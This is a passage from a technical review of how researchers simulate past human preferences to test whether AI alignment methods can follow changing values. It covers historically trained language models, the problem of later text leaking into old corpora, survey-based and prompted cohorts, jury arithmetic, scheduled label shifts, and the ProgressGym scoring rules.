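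The text also passed through a modern model. Scans of old books are full of errors, so Qiu and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small model, process all the text in chunks. They instructed it to correct errors, delete notes by modern editors, and translate old English and other languages into modern English as faithfully as possible. Wherever Mistral-7B changed the text, the 16th-century model learned from a 21st-century paraphrase. A translator must decide, for instance, whether "charity" in a Tudor sermon means Christian love or giving to the poor, and a modern model may well choose the modern sense.

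Later editors are another source of leakage. Any introduction or footnote that Mistral-7B missed stayed in the text, and so did any wording that an editor had quietly modernized. Some texts may also be misdated. If a catalogue gave only a range of years, the researchers assigned the middle year, so a text dated between 1650 and 1730 counted as 17th-century even if it was written in the 18th.

The 3,000 examples trained every model to respond like a modern assistant, though they look harmless by comparison, and GPT-4's output determined what counted as neutral. Medical advice that never mentions God may seem neutral now, but perhaps not to a reader in 1550.

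Qiu and colleagues tested whether the 8B models for the nine centuries differed. They put thousands of moral questions to each model and condensed its answers into a profile of 19 numbers. They compared the profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two profiles have the same proportions. On questions about worldview, similarity mostly fell as the centuries grew further apart, as one would expect, but on moral foundations it stayed high across all nine centuries.

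The researchers think the models are similar because some basic parts of morality have been stable throughout history. But the models would also look alike if further training had barely changed what they all inherited from Llama 3. The similarity measure is another reason for doubt, because it tends to be high when all the scores are positive. For example, if one century scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on five foundations, and another scored 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7, their similarity would be 0.90 even though their priorities are quite different.

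The researchers later trained a second set of models, rescaled the measure, and added an ordinary Llama 3 as a control. The control improves the design, because if a model trained on a century's writing closely matches it, the model has probably learned little from that writing. The researchers concede that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

### The move to training from scratch

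Since 2024, several groups have compared the two routes or built models from scratch. Underwood and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-4o further on about two thousand passages from 1905–1914, after which the dating program could hardly distinguish its output from real passages from the period. They also used GPT-1914, a model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, which did about as well.

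People were better than the dating program at telling the model's writing from real period text. The researchers chose 250 passages on topics that people understood differently a century ago, such as the disease beriberi, which many then blamed on a fungus. They trained the small model on questions that these passages answered, holding back the ones they would test it on. Experts then saw four answers to each question and had to pick the one from a real period source. They picked the real one 56% of the time, the further-trained model's answer 30% of the time, and the answers of two unmodified modern models a combined 14% of the time. Further training therefore helped a great deal but left a visible gap. The training was also very light, costing $29.50, and ProgressGym's models were trained on far more old text.

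Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) also favor training from scratch. They trained models on modest historical collections to study how words change meaning, and found that these models kept the periods more separate than modern models with further training did.

Larger models trained from scratch soon followed, also known as vintage or historically bounded models:

- TimeCapsule, which Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained on mostly British publications.
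- Ranke-4B, a family of models by Göttlich and colleagues, named after the historian Leopold von Ranke.
- Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, announced in April 2026 as the largest such model they knew of.
- TypewriterLM, released in June 2026, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained mainly on books from Harvard's library.
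- Wieszcz-XIX, a set of small Polish models that Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, documents in unusual detail.

The table gives the amount of text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads, except for TimeCapsule.

| Model | Parameters | Period of the text | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 16 billion words |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | up to a cutoff between 1913 and 1946 | 80 billion tokens |
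| Talkie | 13 billion | up to 1930 | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 0.35 billion | 1800–1918 | 6.7 billion tokens |

The supply of text limits the size of these models. A common rule, which Kocur cites, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Talkie meets it exactly. TypewriterLM's collection is enough for fewer than 3 billion parameters by this rule, so Luo and colleagues went through it two and a half times in training.

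The shortage of text is severe for earlier centuries. ProgressGym's copy of Early English Books Online, a large collection of early printed books, holds about 7 billion characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is enough to train a model of fewer than 100 million parameters. GPT-1914 has almost eight times that many, and Underwood and colleagues still found its writing less coherent than GPT-4o's. A 16th-century annotator that can follow a question about divorce therefore has to start from a modern model, or at least from text of other periods.

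### Choosing a cutoff

The first decision in training from scratch is the cutoff date for the text. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. Luo and colleagues chose the last year before the First World War. Grigorian and Yaghoobian stopped in 1875, just before the telephone, practical electric light and the gasoline car. Ranke-4B has five cutoffs, which iamwil's *History-LLMs Project* lists as 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

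A cutoff is only the latest date of the training text, and most of the text may be much older. The historian Benjamin Breen tested Talkie in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026). He asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. When he asked for the current US president, it sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and once James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. A cohort built from Talkie and labeled 1930 would therefore mix the attitudes of several generations. Some of its members might judge a question about women's suffrage as people did before any country had granted it.

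One remedy is to set a start date as well. GPT-1914 is trained on only 34 years of books, which ties it more closely to its period but gives it less training data. Another remedy is to train a series of models in the same way with different cutoffs, as with Ranke-4B. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* does this for recent years, with a version for every month from 2013 to 2024. Any difference between two models in such a series should come from the added text. But a later cutoff adds new writing without removing the old, so the series will tend to understate how much opinion has changed.

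### Reading old print

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of this text comes from scanned pages. Software converts the scans into characters, but it makes many mistakes with old type and complicated layouts. *Introducing talkie* shows a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which "emerald green" comes out as "e^merald ^reen". In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

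A modern AI model can read the pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that such models sometimes insert modern facts into the text. They are building their own reader for old print. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) cites Levchenko's finding that AI readers of 18th-century Russian books modernized some of the text and made other parts look older than they were. Levchenko attributes this to the models treating "old" as a single style instead of recognizing a particular period.

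The builders of these models therefore clean the text cautiously. Grigorian and Yaghoobian kept old punctuation and spellings such as "connexion", and mainly removed scanning errors. Like Luo and colleagues, they also trained their own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because a modern one breaks old words into odd pieces. ProgressGym had made the opposite trade-off, using text that is easier to read but partly rewritten by a modern model.

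Errors can remain after all of this. In a sample that Kocur corrected by hand, only 0.68% of characters were wrong where the text was legible, but 45% of the passages were too damaged to correct. For an annotator, scattered misprints probably matter less than their effect on how much the model learns. A model that learns less from each page understands everything less well, including the arguments people made about right and wrong.

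### Keeping later text out

Training from scratch removes the largest source of leakage, the modern base model. The remaining leakage comes from the training documents. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives typical cases: a 1925 book with a preface added in a 1960 edition, a wrong date in a library catalogue, and footnotes added long after a book was written.

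Journals cause a less obvious problem. Library records may date a whole series by its first year, so a journal founded in 1890 can bring in volumes from the 1960s. Luo and colleagues discovered this when TypewriterLM gave correct information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to volumes with misleading dates.

Developers can date training texts strictly from the start. In a forum thread between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), Göttlich said that his team drops documents whose source gives an uncertain date, and uses the latest year when a document has several possible dates. This is safer for enforcing a cutoff than ProgressGym's use of the middle year, which can let later text through. The team also checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but none from after it.

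The next step is to search the text itself. For Talkie, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that detects telltale word sequences and used it to filter out documents. Some later material still got through. An earlier version of Talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The released version also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

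Kocur shows why it is difficult to find later text by searching for words. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the Polish press of 1914, so the word is not a sure sign of later text. The year 1989 in an encyclopedia entry was a misreading of 1289, and an article from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan would run until then. Kocur had to read examples by hand and drop many words from the search list.

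Some modern books contain no words that reveal their date. Kocur found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions by checking where they came from, and the date field in the catalogue had flagged none of them. After training, he also found 90 documents of later text, mostly modern translations of older books, in a library of literary works. They made up only 0.04% of the text. Counting every work whose author or translator lived past 1918 raised the share to 0.38%, which he gives as an upper limit for that source.

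Even such small shares can amount to a lot of text, because these collections are huge. If a tenth of a percent of Talkie's text came from after 1930, that would be 260 million tokens, or about two thousand books. In a test by Luo and colleagues, none of the historical models could describe more than 1% of events from after its cutoff. But most could describe few earlier events either, so a low figure may partly reflect a weak model.

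These checks all look for facts, but a simulated annotator depends on values. A modern introduction that deplores an author's opinion of women may teach the model a later attitude without mentioning anything datable, such as the Civil Rights Act. Luo and colleagues say their tests could miss leaked social values, because finding them requires drawing out particular responses and judging each one. The judge would also have to know what people of the period thought. When Underwood and colleagues asked experts whether a passage was plausible for 1914, the experts agreed only moderately, and one difficulty was deciding how ethnocentric a plausible writer should be.

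### Teaching the model to converse

A model trained only on old books still has to learn to answer questions. Training it on modern examples of requests and answers would introduce modern knowledge and manners, and there are no chatbot transcripts from 1913 to use instead.

Levine and colleagues turned old books with a regular structure (etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and fable collections) into pairs of requests and answers, and trained Talkie on those pairs. Talkie then answered new requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, judged the answers. Further training made Talkie more likely to give the kind of answer Claude preferred. Its average mark for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the researchers trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and another Claude model.

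The judge in this process acts as a modern annotator, so a researcher who uses Talkie to simulate an annotator from the past is using a model already trained to satisfy a judge from 2026. The judge rated how well Talkie followed instructions, which may have little to do with its moral views, but the two are hard to separate. For example, a blunt refusal to discuss divorce might be authentic for the period and still get a low mark. After this step, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the step shapes Talkie's behavior anachronistically, and they hope that later models can use period-trained judges instead.

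The period manuals also affect how the model talks. Breen observes that Talkie sounds late Victorian in conversation, though the underlying model was trained on plenty of material from the 1920s. One of the manuals dates from 1859. Etiquette books also describe how people were supposed to behave, so a model trained on them may sound more proper than most people of the time.

Luo and colleagues imposed a stricter rule on TypewriterLM. Each answer in its training examples comes from a passage written before 1913 and may contain only words from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejects any answer that breaks the rule. Claude Opus, another modern model, wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked these questions for knowledge from 1913 or later. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for existing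 answers, which produced almost 288,000 more question-and-answer pairs.

This keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, and most of the questions come from a period-trained model. Modern judgment still enters through selection, since language models ranked the first examples and filtered the later ones. The rule also checks only words, so an answer that dropped "not" from "women ought not to vote" would pass despite reversing the meaning. Such an error is unlikely because the answers are taken closely from the sources.

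Developers of commercial models also train them to avoid offensive statements. Grigorian and Yaghoobian left this training out of TimeCapsule because they considered a model without Victorian prejudice useless for studying it. In TimeCapsule, the word "progress" sits close to "empire" and "dominion", while in a modern model it sits close to "improvement" and "invention". Likewise, a model that declines to rank a response defending the husband's authority, or always ranks it last, cannot stand in for an annotator who agreed with that response.

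Underwood and colleagues doubt that any method can solve this problem completely. Models have no real conversation between a person of 1914 and a questioner from this century to imitate, so every historical chatbot compromises between authenticity and fluency.

### Turning a model into an annotator

Once a model can answer questions, researchers can collect judgments from it much as they would from a person. In ProgressGym, Qiu and colleagues give each century's model a question with two possible answers and record which one it chooses. The choice can depend on the wording, so to measure a model's values they ask each question in several forms and average the probabilities of each answer.

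The order of the options can matter too. Suppose a model prefers response A with probability 0.7 when A comes first and 0.6 when B comes first. The average is 0.65, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.6 in favor of A under the Bradley–Terry model. A researcher can fit a reward model either to the averaged probability or to individual choices drawn from it.

The researcher could instead use a model that only continues text, and compare how probable it finds each response as a continuation of the request. This avoids conversational training and the modern influence that comes with it. But it measures what people of the period were likely to write rather than what they would have approved of. It also penalizes modern wording. Luo and colleagues found that two of three historical models did better on a modern test after it was rewritten in older prose. A response in favor of the husband's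 authority could rank lower simply because it uses the English of 2026. The candidate responses would therefore have to be translated into comparable period language, probably by another modern model.

The question also has to be about something that existed in the period. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian prompted TimeCapsule with the word "computer", it continued with text about an enlarged lung full of pus. They see a historical logic in this, from calculation to mortality statistics to disease. A plainer explanation is that a small model met an unfamiliar word and switched to medical prose, of which its training data contained a good deal. Either way, its judgment of two responses about computers would not be evidence of Victorian values.

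### One voice per century

An alignment test needs a population, and a single model of a century doesn't provide one. SourceForge's *History LLMs* describes the Ranke-4B models as "aggregate witnesses" to the written culture of their time. ProgressGym likewise uses one model to represent the values of a whole century.

Sampling many answers from such a model gives variety, but it doesn't reproduce how opinions go together in individual people. Suppose 60% of a population are progressives who favor both divorce and votes for women, and 40% are traditionalists who oppose both. A model that matches the average will favor each reform with probability 0.6, so its answers to either question alone will match the population's. But if each answer is drawn independently, 48% of the simulated people will favor one reform and oppose the other, which nobody in the original population does. If a jury consists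 of thirty copies of this model, fitting weights to each copy's choices recovers the same average person with different random errors, so the voting rules have no real disagreement to settle.

Researchers can ask the model to play different people, as Freedman did in the workshop version of the paper. But the range of characters a model produces by default is narrow. When Breen asked Talkie 70 times about its occupation, age and home, its answers mostly described men, often in London, with jobs such as physician and journalist. These are the kinds of people who published, and telling the model to play a farm servant cannot supply opinions that hardly any text recorded.

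Breen suggests two ways to get more varied voices. One is to train the same base model to converse using different kinds of sources, such as the records of London's Old Bailey criminal court instead of etiquette manuals. The other is to build characters from documents about ordinary people. He imagines a thousand French peasants, artisans and priests from the late 18th century, based on wills, parish registers and court testimony, debating whether to overthrow the monarchy. Such records could help researchers decide how many people of each kind to include in a cohort. They would contain less information about what those people valued, so the model would have to fill that in from what others wrote.

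## Using survey records and scheduled shifts in preference data

Since the 1930s, pollsters have asked ordinary people what they think, including people who never published anything. Researchers can build cohorts from these records. They can also ask a modern language model to answer as a voter from 1985, for example, and check its answers against the polls. A third option, which needs no historical records, is to take present-day preference data and change the labels at a chosen date.

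### Filling gaps in a survey

The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked Americans for their opinions since 1972, but has asked most questions only once or twice. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model to estimate the missing answers. Their data cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions. They reduced every answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree.

The model represents each question, respondent and survey year as a list of 50 numbers. The numbers for a question come from a language model that has processed the question's wording. The numbers for respondents and years start random, and training adjusts them until the model reproduces the known answers. Another network combines the three lists into the probability that a given person would agree. A weighted average of these probabilities over all respondents in a year estimates the share of people in the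 country who would agree.

To test the model, Kim and Lee hid every answer to a question in a given year and had the model predict the share who agreed. The prediction fell within 5 percentage points of the true share 74% of the time. The average error was 3.4 points when the GSS had asked the question both before and after the hidden year, and 4.6 points when it had asked only afterwards. Kim and Lee estimated support for same-sex marriage back to 1972 from answers collected since 2006. The estimates closely followed 16 polls that other organizations took between 1992 and 2015.

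Those polls come from the Roper Center, an archive with surveys going back to 1935. When the GSS and a Roper poll included the same question in the same year, their results differed by 11 points on average. In years when the GSS left the question out, the model's estimates differed from the Roper polls by 12 points. The model is therefore nearly as close to outside polls as the GSS is. Because surveys can differ this much, a researcher who takes one cohort from the GSS and another from Gallup may mistake a difference between pollsters for a change in values.

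The model seems to learn about a period mostly from the people interviewed then. When Kim and Lee shuffled the numbers representing years, accuracy hardly fell, but when they shuffled those representing respondents, it fell a lot. Each respondent was interviewed in only one year, so a person's other answers already contain much of the information about that year. The method therefore needs real interviews from the period, which limits it to the last few decades.

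A simulated annotator also has to judge pairs of AI responses, which survey respondents never did. In the closest test, Kim and Lee removed some questions from the data entirely, and only 17.5% of the predictions for those questions came within 5 points. It is safer to stay close to the survey questions, for example by writing one response that agrees with a survey statement and one that disagrees, and treating each person's recorded answer as the choice. The cohort's opinions are then real, but they don't show whether a response is clear, kind or useful.

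For juries, it also matters that the model underestimates how much people within most demographic groups differ from each other, and that it is less accurate for racial minorities, political independents and people with less education. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proposes a correction for population estimates. The method compares predicted with actual answers among people who were interviewed, and adjusts the overall estimate by the difference. If the model predicts 48% support among the interviewed people and 42% of them support the policy, an overall prediction of 50% becomes 44%. The method needs some real answers to the question, and it corrects the average without identifying which individual predictions were wrong.

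### Asking a modern model to play a respondent

Role prompts need no training. Argyle and colleagues introduced the approach in *Out of One, Many* (2022), using GPT-3, an early large language model. They gave it descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Study, including age, race and party, and had it answer in their place. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.90–0.94 between GPT-3's answers and the participants' own.

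Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found simulated survey answers less reliable. They had ChatGPT play survey participants and rate how warmly they felt toward 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the real survey, but individual ratings varied too little from person to person. Relationships between personal characteristics and ratings often differed significantly from the real ones, and the answers were sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

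One cause may be how researchers collect the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly described a population as split 70 to 30 between two answers, but chose the majority answer every time when asked 200 times to give one person's answer. Simulating 200 annotators this way would give them all the same opinion. Researchers can instead ask the model for the percentages and draw individual answers from them, which restores the spread but not the connections between one person's opinions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that models without conversational training are better suited to writing in different people's voices, though it still recommends checking them against real population data.

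Because the answers depend on the prompt's wording, researchers also have a lot of freedom in choosing prompts, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that this is a danger. A researcher who tries ten prompts for 1985 may keep the one whose answers sound most like 1985.

### Naming the year

For a historical cohort, the prompt also has to get the model to answer as people did at the time. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) tested this on 10,360 cases in which people in the same country answered the same survey question in two different years. The surveys cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. The researchers told six language models the country and the year, and asked what percentage of people chose each answer.

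They measured change by how far opinion moved along the answer scale. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018. Counting from the "very good" end of the scale, the cumulative shares in the two years differ by 12, 32 and 31 points at the first three options. These average 25 points, a change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, so a cohort that always gave the most common answer would show no change.

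When real opinion had moved by 0.20 or more, the models' predictions typically moved only 26–40% as far, depending on the model. These figures exclude the 10–33% of cases in which the predictions did not move at all. The models predicted the direction of change better than its size, but their accuracy varied by topic. For larger changes, they got the direction right 94% of the time on family questions and only about half the time on democracy and social inequality. When opinion had barely changed, they still predicted a noticeable change in about a third of cases.

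*SocioBench* (2025) compared how accurately models predicted answers in survey rounds a decade apart and found no systematic decline. Accuracy rose by 2 points on religion and fell by 5 on work. This doesn't show that the models tracked changes in opinion, because a model can be equally accurate in both rounds while giving nearly the same answers in each. Saha and colleagues found this pattern in most cases where opinion had changed, with the predictions for both years closer to the real answers from one year than to those from the other.

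In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) studied when values changed. They placed 40 countries on a map with two axes: traditional to secular values, and concern with security to tolerance and self-expression. They then compared each country's path since about 1999 with the paths produced by four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models' paths covered 45–68% of the actual distance.

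The researchers then shuffled each model's movements among the periods between surveys. If a model's path captures when a country changed, shuffling should make the path fit worse. Shuffling worsened the fit in every version of the test for Gemini 3.6 Flash and in none for Qwen3.6-Plus. Six countries had clearly turned back toward earlier values, but the models reproduced both the turn and at least half of the movement in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model.

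A modern model can therefore exaggerate the past when it writes old prose, as *Chronologic* found, and understate it when it answers a survey. No single correction would fix both errors. A cohort made from year prompts should at least match the polls from both years before anyone treats the difference between its answers for those years as value drift.

### From a percentage to a jury

Even an accurate poll doesn't determine what the annotators should be like. Gallup found in 1996 that 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage. Suppose a researcher wants annotators from that year to compare response A, which supports legalization, with response B, which opposes it, and assumes that people would choose as they answered the poll. If all the annotators are identical, each must choose A with a probability of 0.27. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the gap between the scores:

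$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.27}{0.73} \approx -1.0$$

A divided population fits the poll just as well. Say firm supporters score A 4 points above B, and firm opponents score it 4 points below. A supporter then chooses A 98.2% of the time and an opponent 1.8% of the time. If $s$ is the share of supporters, the poll requires

$$0.982\,s + 0.018\,(1 - s) = 0.27,$$

which gives a share of about 26%.

The two populations produce the same poll results but different jury votes. A juror ranks the responses by score, without the noise, so a slight preference for B counts as much as a strong one. If the weights are fitted accurately, all 30 members of a jury with identical members vote for B, while about 8 members of a divided jury vote for A. The table shows the same calculation for later Gallup polls, with the 2022 and 2026 figures taken from Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The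 US After Years Of Growth*.

| Year | Support | Score gap if annotators are identical | Votes for A, identical jury of 30 | Votes for A, divided jury of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | −1.0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2004 | 42% | −0.3 | 0 | 13 |
| 2016 | 61% | 0.4 | 30 | 18 |
| 2022 | 71% | 0.9 | 30 | 22 |
| 2026 | 65% | 0.6 | 30 | 20 |

The identical jury turns decades of gradual change into one sudden switch. It also misses the recent decline completely.

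When a jury mixes periods, as some of Freedman's do, the winner can also depend on whether the annotators within each year are identical or divided, even with the same polls and voting rule. In a jury of 12 people from 1996 and 18 from 2016, A wins by 18 votes to 12 if the annotators within each year are identical. If they are divided, A gets about 3 votes from 1996 and 11 from 2016, and loses by 14 to 16.

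Interviewing the same people twice would help tell the populations apart. Identical annotators would change their answer 39% of the time, and the divided ones less than 4% of the time. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people changed theirs 6–20% of the time, although opinions on marriage may be more or less stable than opinions on kidneys. The GSS data that Kim and Lee used come from separate samples, so they can't show how often a person's answer changes. Panel surveys return to the same people, but often after several years, when some will have really changed their minds. Americans' Changing Lives, which *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) uses to test language models, ran six rounds between 1986 and 2019.

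Breaking a poll down by group also narrows down which simulated populations fit it. In the 2026 Gallup poll, 37% of Republicans supported legal same-sex marriage, compared with majorities of Democrats and independents (Fortune, 2026). Identical annotators cannot produce that pattern. A researcher could give each party its own distribution of weights, but would still have to decide how firmly people within each party hold their views.

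### Changing the labels on a schedule

With a scheduled shift, the researcher knows every preference because a program assigns it. Son and colleagues used such data to test a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the separate reward model. Their variant gives older comparisons less weight. A comparison from step $t$, when the present is step $T$, gets the weight

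$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

They spread the training data over 100 steps and changed the preferences in three ways:

- In a set of survey questions about global issues, preferences moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil.
- In a set of chatbot responses, one reward model supplied the labels up to a chosen step, and a different one supplied them afterwards.
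- In a set of risky requests, the labels first favored helpful responses and later favored safe ones, with either a sudden or a gradual change.

The test data always followed the final preferences. Suppose the reward model changes at step 81 and the old and new models disagree on every comparison. The new labels make up only 20% of the training data, and ordinary DPO mostly learns the old preferences. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, that 20% carries about 65% of the total weight.

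The results fit this arithmetic. When the change came late and affected most comparisons, the weighted method predicted the final preferences correctly up to 20 percentage points more often than ordinary methods. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, the weighted method did about as well as ordinary DPO. On the survey questions, it was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the ordinary methods. Adding the time step to the prompt made no real difference to ordinary DPO's results.

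A known schedule lets researchers find out where a method fails and why. They can move the switch from step 51 to step 81 and keep everything else the same, but they can't change when American opinion shifted in the historical record. However, a method can also end up using knowledge of the schedule. For the helpful-and-safe data, Son and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch, which a developer facing real change would not know. This may have mattered little, since in a simpler simulation the final accuracy was stable for values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.9. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes a known limit on total drift.

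The schedule also needs checking, because the formula that Son and colleagues print for the gradual change has its two weights reversed. Under the printed formula, preferences would jump to safety at step 33, drift back to helpfulness, and jump to safety again at step 66. This is probably a mistake only in the text, but if the code contained it too, the test of gradual change would include two sudden changes.

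The main drawback of scheduled shifts is their lack of realism. The first dataset uses a difference between countries as a substitute for change over time, and both reward models in the second are modern. Preferences also move from one fixed point to another and stay there, whereas support for same-sex marriage rose for about 25 years and then fell from 71% to 65%, mostly because Republican support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. A researcher could make a schedule more realistic by having the share of supporters in each party follow the polls. The researcher would still know every annotator's preferences, but the pace and reversal of the shift would come from polling data.

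Later work raises problems that a simple switch leaves out. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a model infer new preferences from a few examples instead of retraining it. It shows theoretically that choices alone may not identify these preferences, and that people's response times can supply the missing information. Labels from a reward model have no response times, so a researcher would have to simulate those too. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, points out that developers also have to decide which older values to keep. If a schedule counts only the newest labels as correct, that decision is already built into the test.

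### Matching the route to the claim

A scheduled shift is the best first test of whether a method follows change. A method that fails when the change is large, clean and fully known is unlikely to succeed with a more realistic population. Cohorts based on surveys can then show whether the method also handles changes of a realistic size, in which some groups' values change and others' don't. Year prompts are a poor choice for this purpose because they shrink the large changes that would test the method most.

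A test of prediction needs recorded answers, with everything after the cutoff removed from the training data. Kim and Lee's estimates for missing years are unsuitable, even if they are accurate, because the model learned from later surveys. Even when they predicted answers to a question for a year after the GSS last asked it, the training data included the same respondents' answers to other questions. A modern model playing someone from 1985 has also learned from later data. A schedule is unsuitable too, because it contains only what the researcher wrote into it.

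Recorded answers and fixed schedules do not respond to an AI system, so none of these routes can show by itself that a method does not hold back change. Surveys could still supply the starting opinions and the usual speed of change for a model in which people do respond, such as the one by Tomašev and colleagues. A researcher could then simulate the population with and without the AI system and compare how long support takes to rise from 27% to 61%.

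## Running and scoring a method on changing values

In each round of a test on a simulated population, the current cohort compares responses, the alignment method updates the AI system on those comparisons, and a scoring rule measures how close the updated system comes to a target. ProgressGym, by Qiu and colleagues, uses three targets: the values of the current century, the values of later centuries, and the values that simulated humans hold after learning from the AI system.

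### Three challenges

Each round represents one century, and a language model trained on that century's writing takes the place of human annotators. The model chooses between two possible responses to each of a set of moral questions, and the alignment method receives those choices. The questions and responses are the same in every round, so the method can track how the choice on each question changes from century to century.

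In the challenge of following changing values, the scorer compares the updated AI system with the current century's model and adds their similarity to a running total. The prediction challenge supplies the same data, but the scorer also compares the AI system with other centuries' models and gives later centuries more weight.

The third challenge, PG-Coevolve, adds the AI system's influence on people. It needs one more language model, a simulated human that changes during the run. Each round has three training steps:

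1. The alignment method updates the AI system on the current century's choices.
2. The researchers train the simulated human on answers from the next century's model. This represents the change that would have happened anyway.
3. They train the simulated human again, this time on answers from the AI system. This represents the AI's influence.

The scorer then compares the simulated human with the models of the different centuries, again with more weight on later ones. If the AI system keeps giving old-fashioned answers, step 3 undoes part of step 2 in every round and the score drops. How much it drops depends on the relative strength of the two steps, which the researchers have to choose because no historical record contains it.

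### Nineteen numbers per model

Qiu and colleagues compared the values of two models using 1,868 questions from a set of moral dilemmas, a moral foundations questionnaire and a worldview questionnaire. They expanded these to 5,104 by varying the form of the questions and having a language model write new scenarios. In one question, a student who has missed a graded assignment can accept the situation or claim a family tragedy to the professor. The probability that a model chooses the honest option counts toward its score for not deceiving.

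A model's profile has 19 such numbers, covering basic moral rules, social rules, considerations such as loyalty to a group, and four worldviews. One of the four is the postmodern worldview, so even the 13th-century model gets a number for an outlook that did not yet exist.

The scorer compares two profiles $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\frac{a_1 b_1 + \dots + a_{19} b_{19}}{\sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_{19}^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2 + \dots + b_{19}^2}}$$

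The similarity is at most 1, and it cannot fall below 0 when all the numbers are positive. The maximum following score is 8, which requires a similarity of 1 in all eight rounds.

The scorer calculates the prediction score by finding, for each century, the AI system's highest similarity to that century or any later one, and then adding up these values. The table shows this calculation for three invented AI systems in a test with four centuries.

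| Similarity to centuries 1 to 4 | Highest from each century onward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 |

All three systems have the same average similarity, but the one that most resembles the final century ranks first. The rule therefore treats later values as the better target, regardless of what those values are.

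Qiu and colleagues give 45 as the maximum score for both the prediction challenge and PG-Coevolve. This is the number of comparisons (9 + 8 + … + 1) if each round counts only the centuries from that point on. But their printed formula counts every century in every round, which would make the maximum 64 with eight rounds and eight centuries, or 81 with nine of each. This discrepancy makes a score expressed as a percentage of 45 hard to interpret.

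### Re-aligning and forecasting

Qiu and colleagues tested two families of methods. A lifelong method re-aligns the AI system to each century's preferences as they arrive. Each round can start from the previous round's system or from the original model. An extrapolative method forecasts a later century's preferences and aligns the system to the forecast. Both families use an ordinary alignment method for training, and the researchers tried reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO.

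The forecast works on one pair of responses at a time. Let $p_j$ be +1 if the model of century $j$ prefers response A and −1 if it prefers B. The method fits a polynomial of degree $M$ through the latest $M+1$ choices and reads off its value $K$ centuries ahead:

$$\tilde{p}_{n+K} = \sum_{j=n-M}^{n} p_j \prod_{k \neq j} \frac{(n+K)-k}{j-k}$$

Here $n$ is the current century, and $k$ runs over the same centuries as $j$. For a straight-line forecast one century ahead, the formula reduces to twice the current choice minus the previous one, so choices of −1 and then +1 give a forecast of +3. For a quadratic forecast two centuries ahead, the formula becomes $3p_{n-2} - 8p_{n-1} + 6p_n$, so choices of −1, −1 and +1 give −3 + 8 + 6 = +11. Extending the differences by hand gives the same result. The choices rise by 0 and then by 2, so the next rises are 4 and 6, which take the sequence to +5 and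 then +11.

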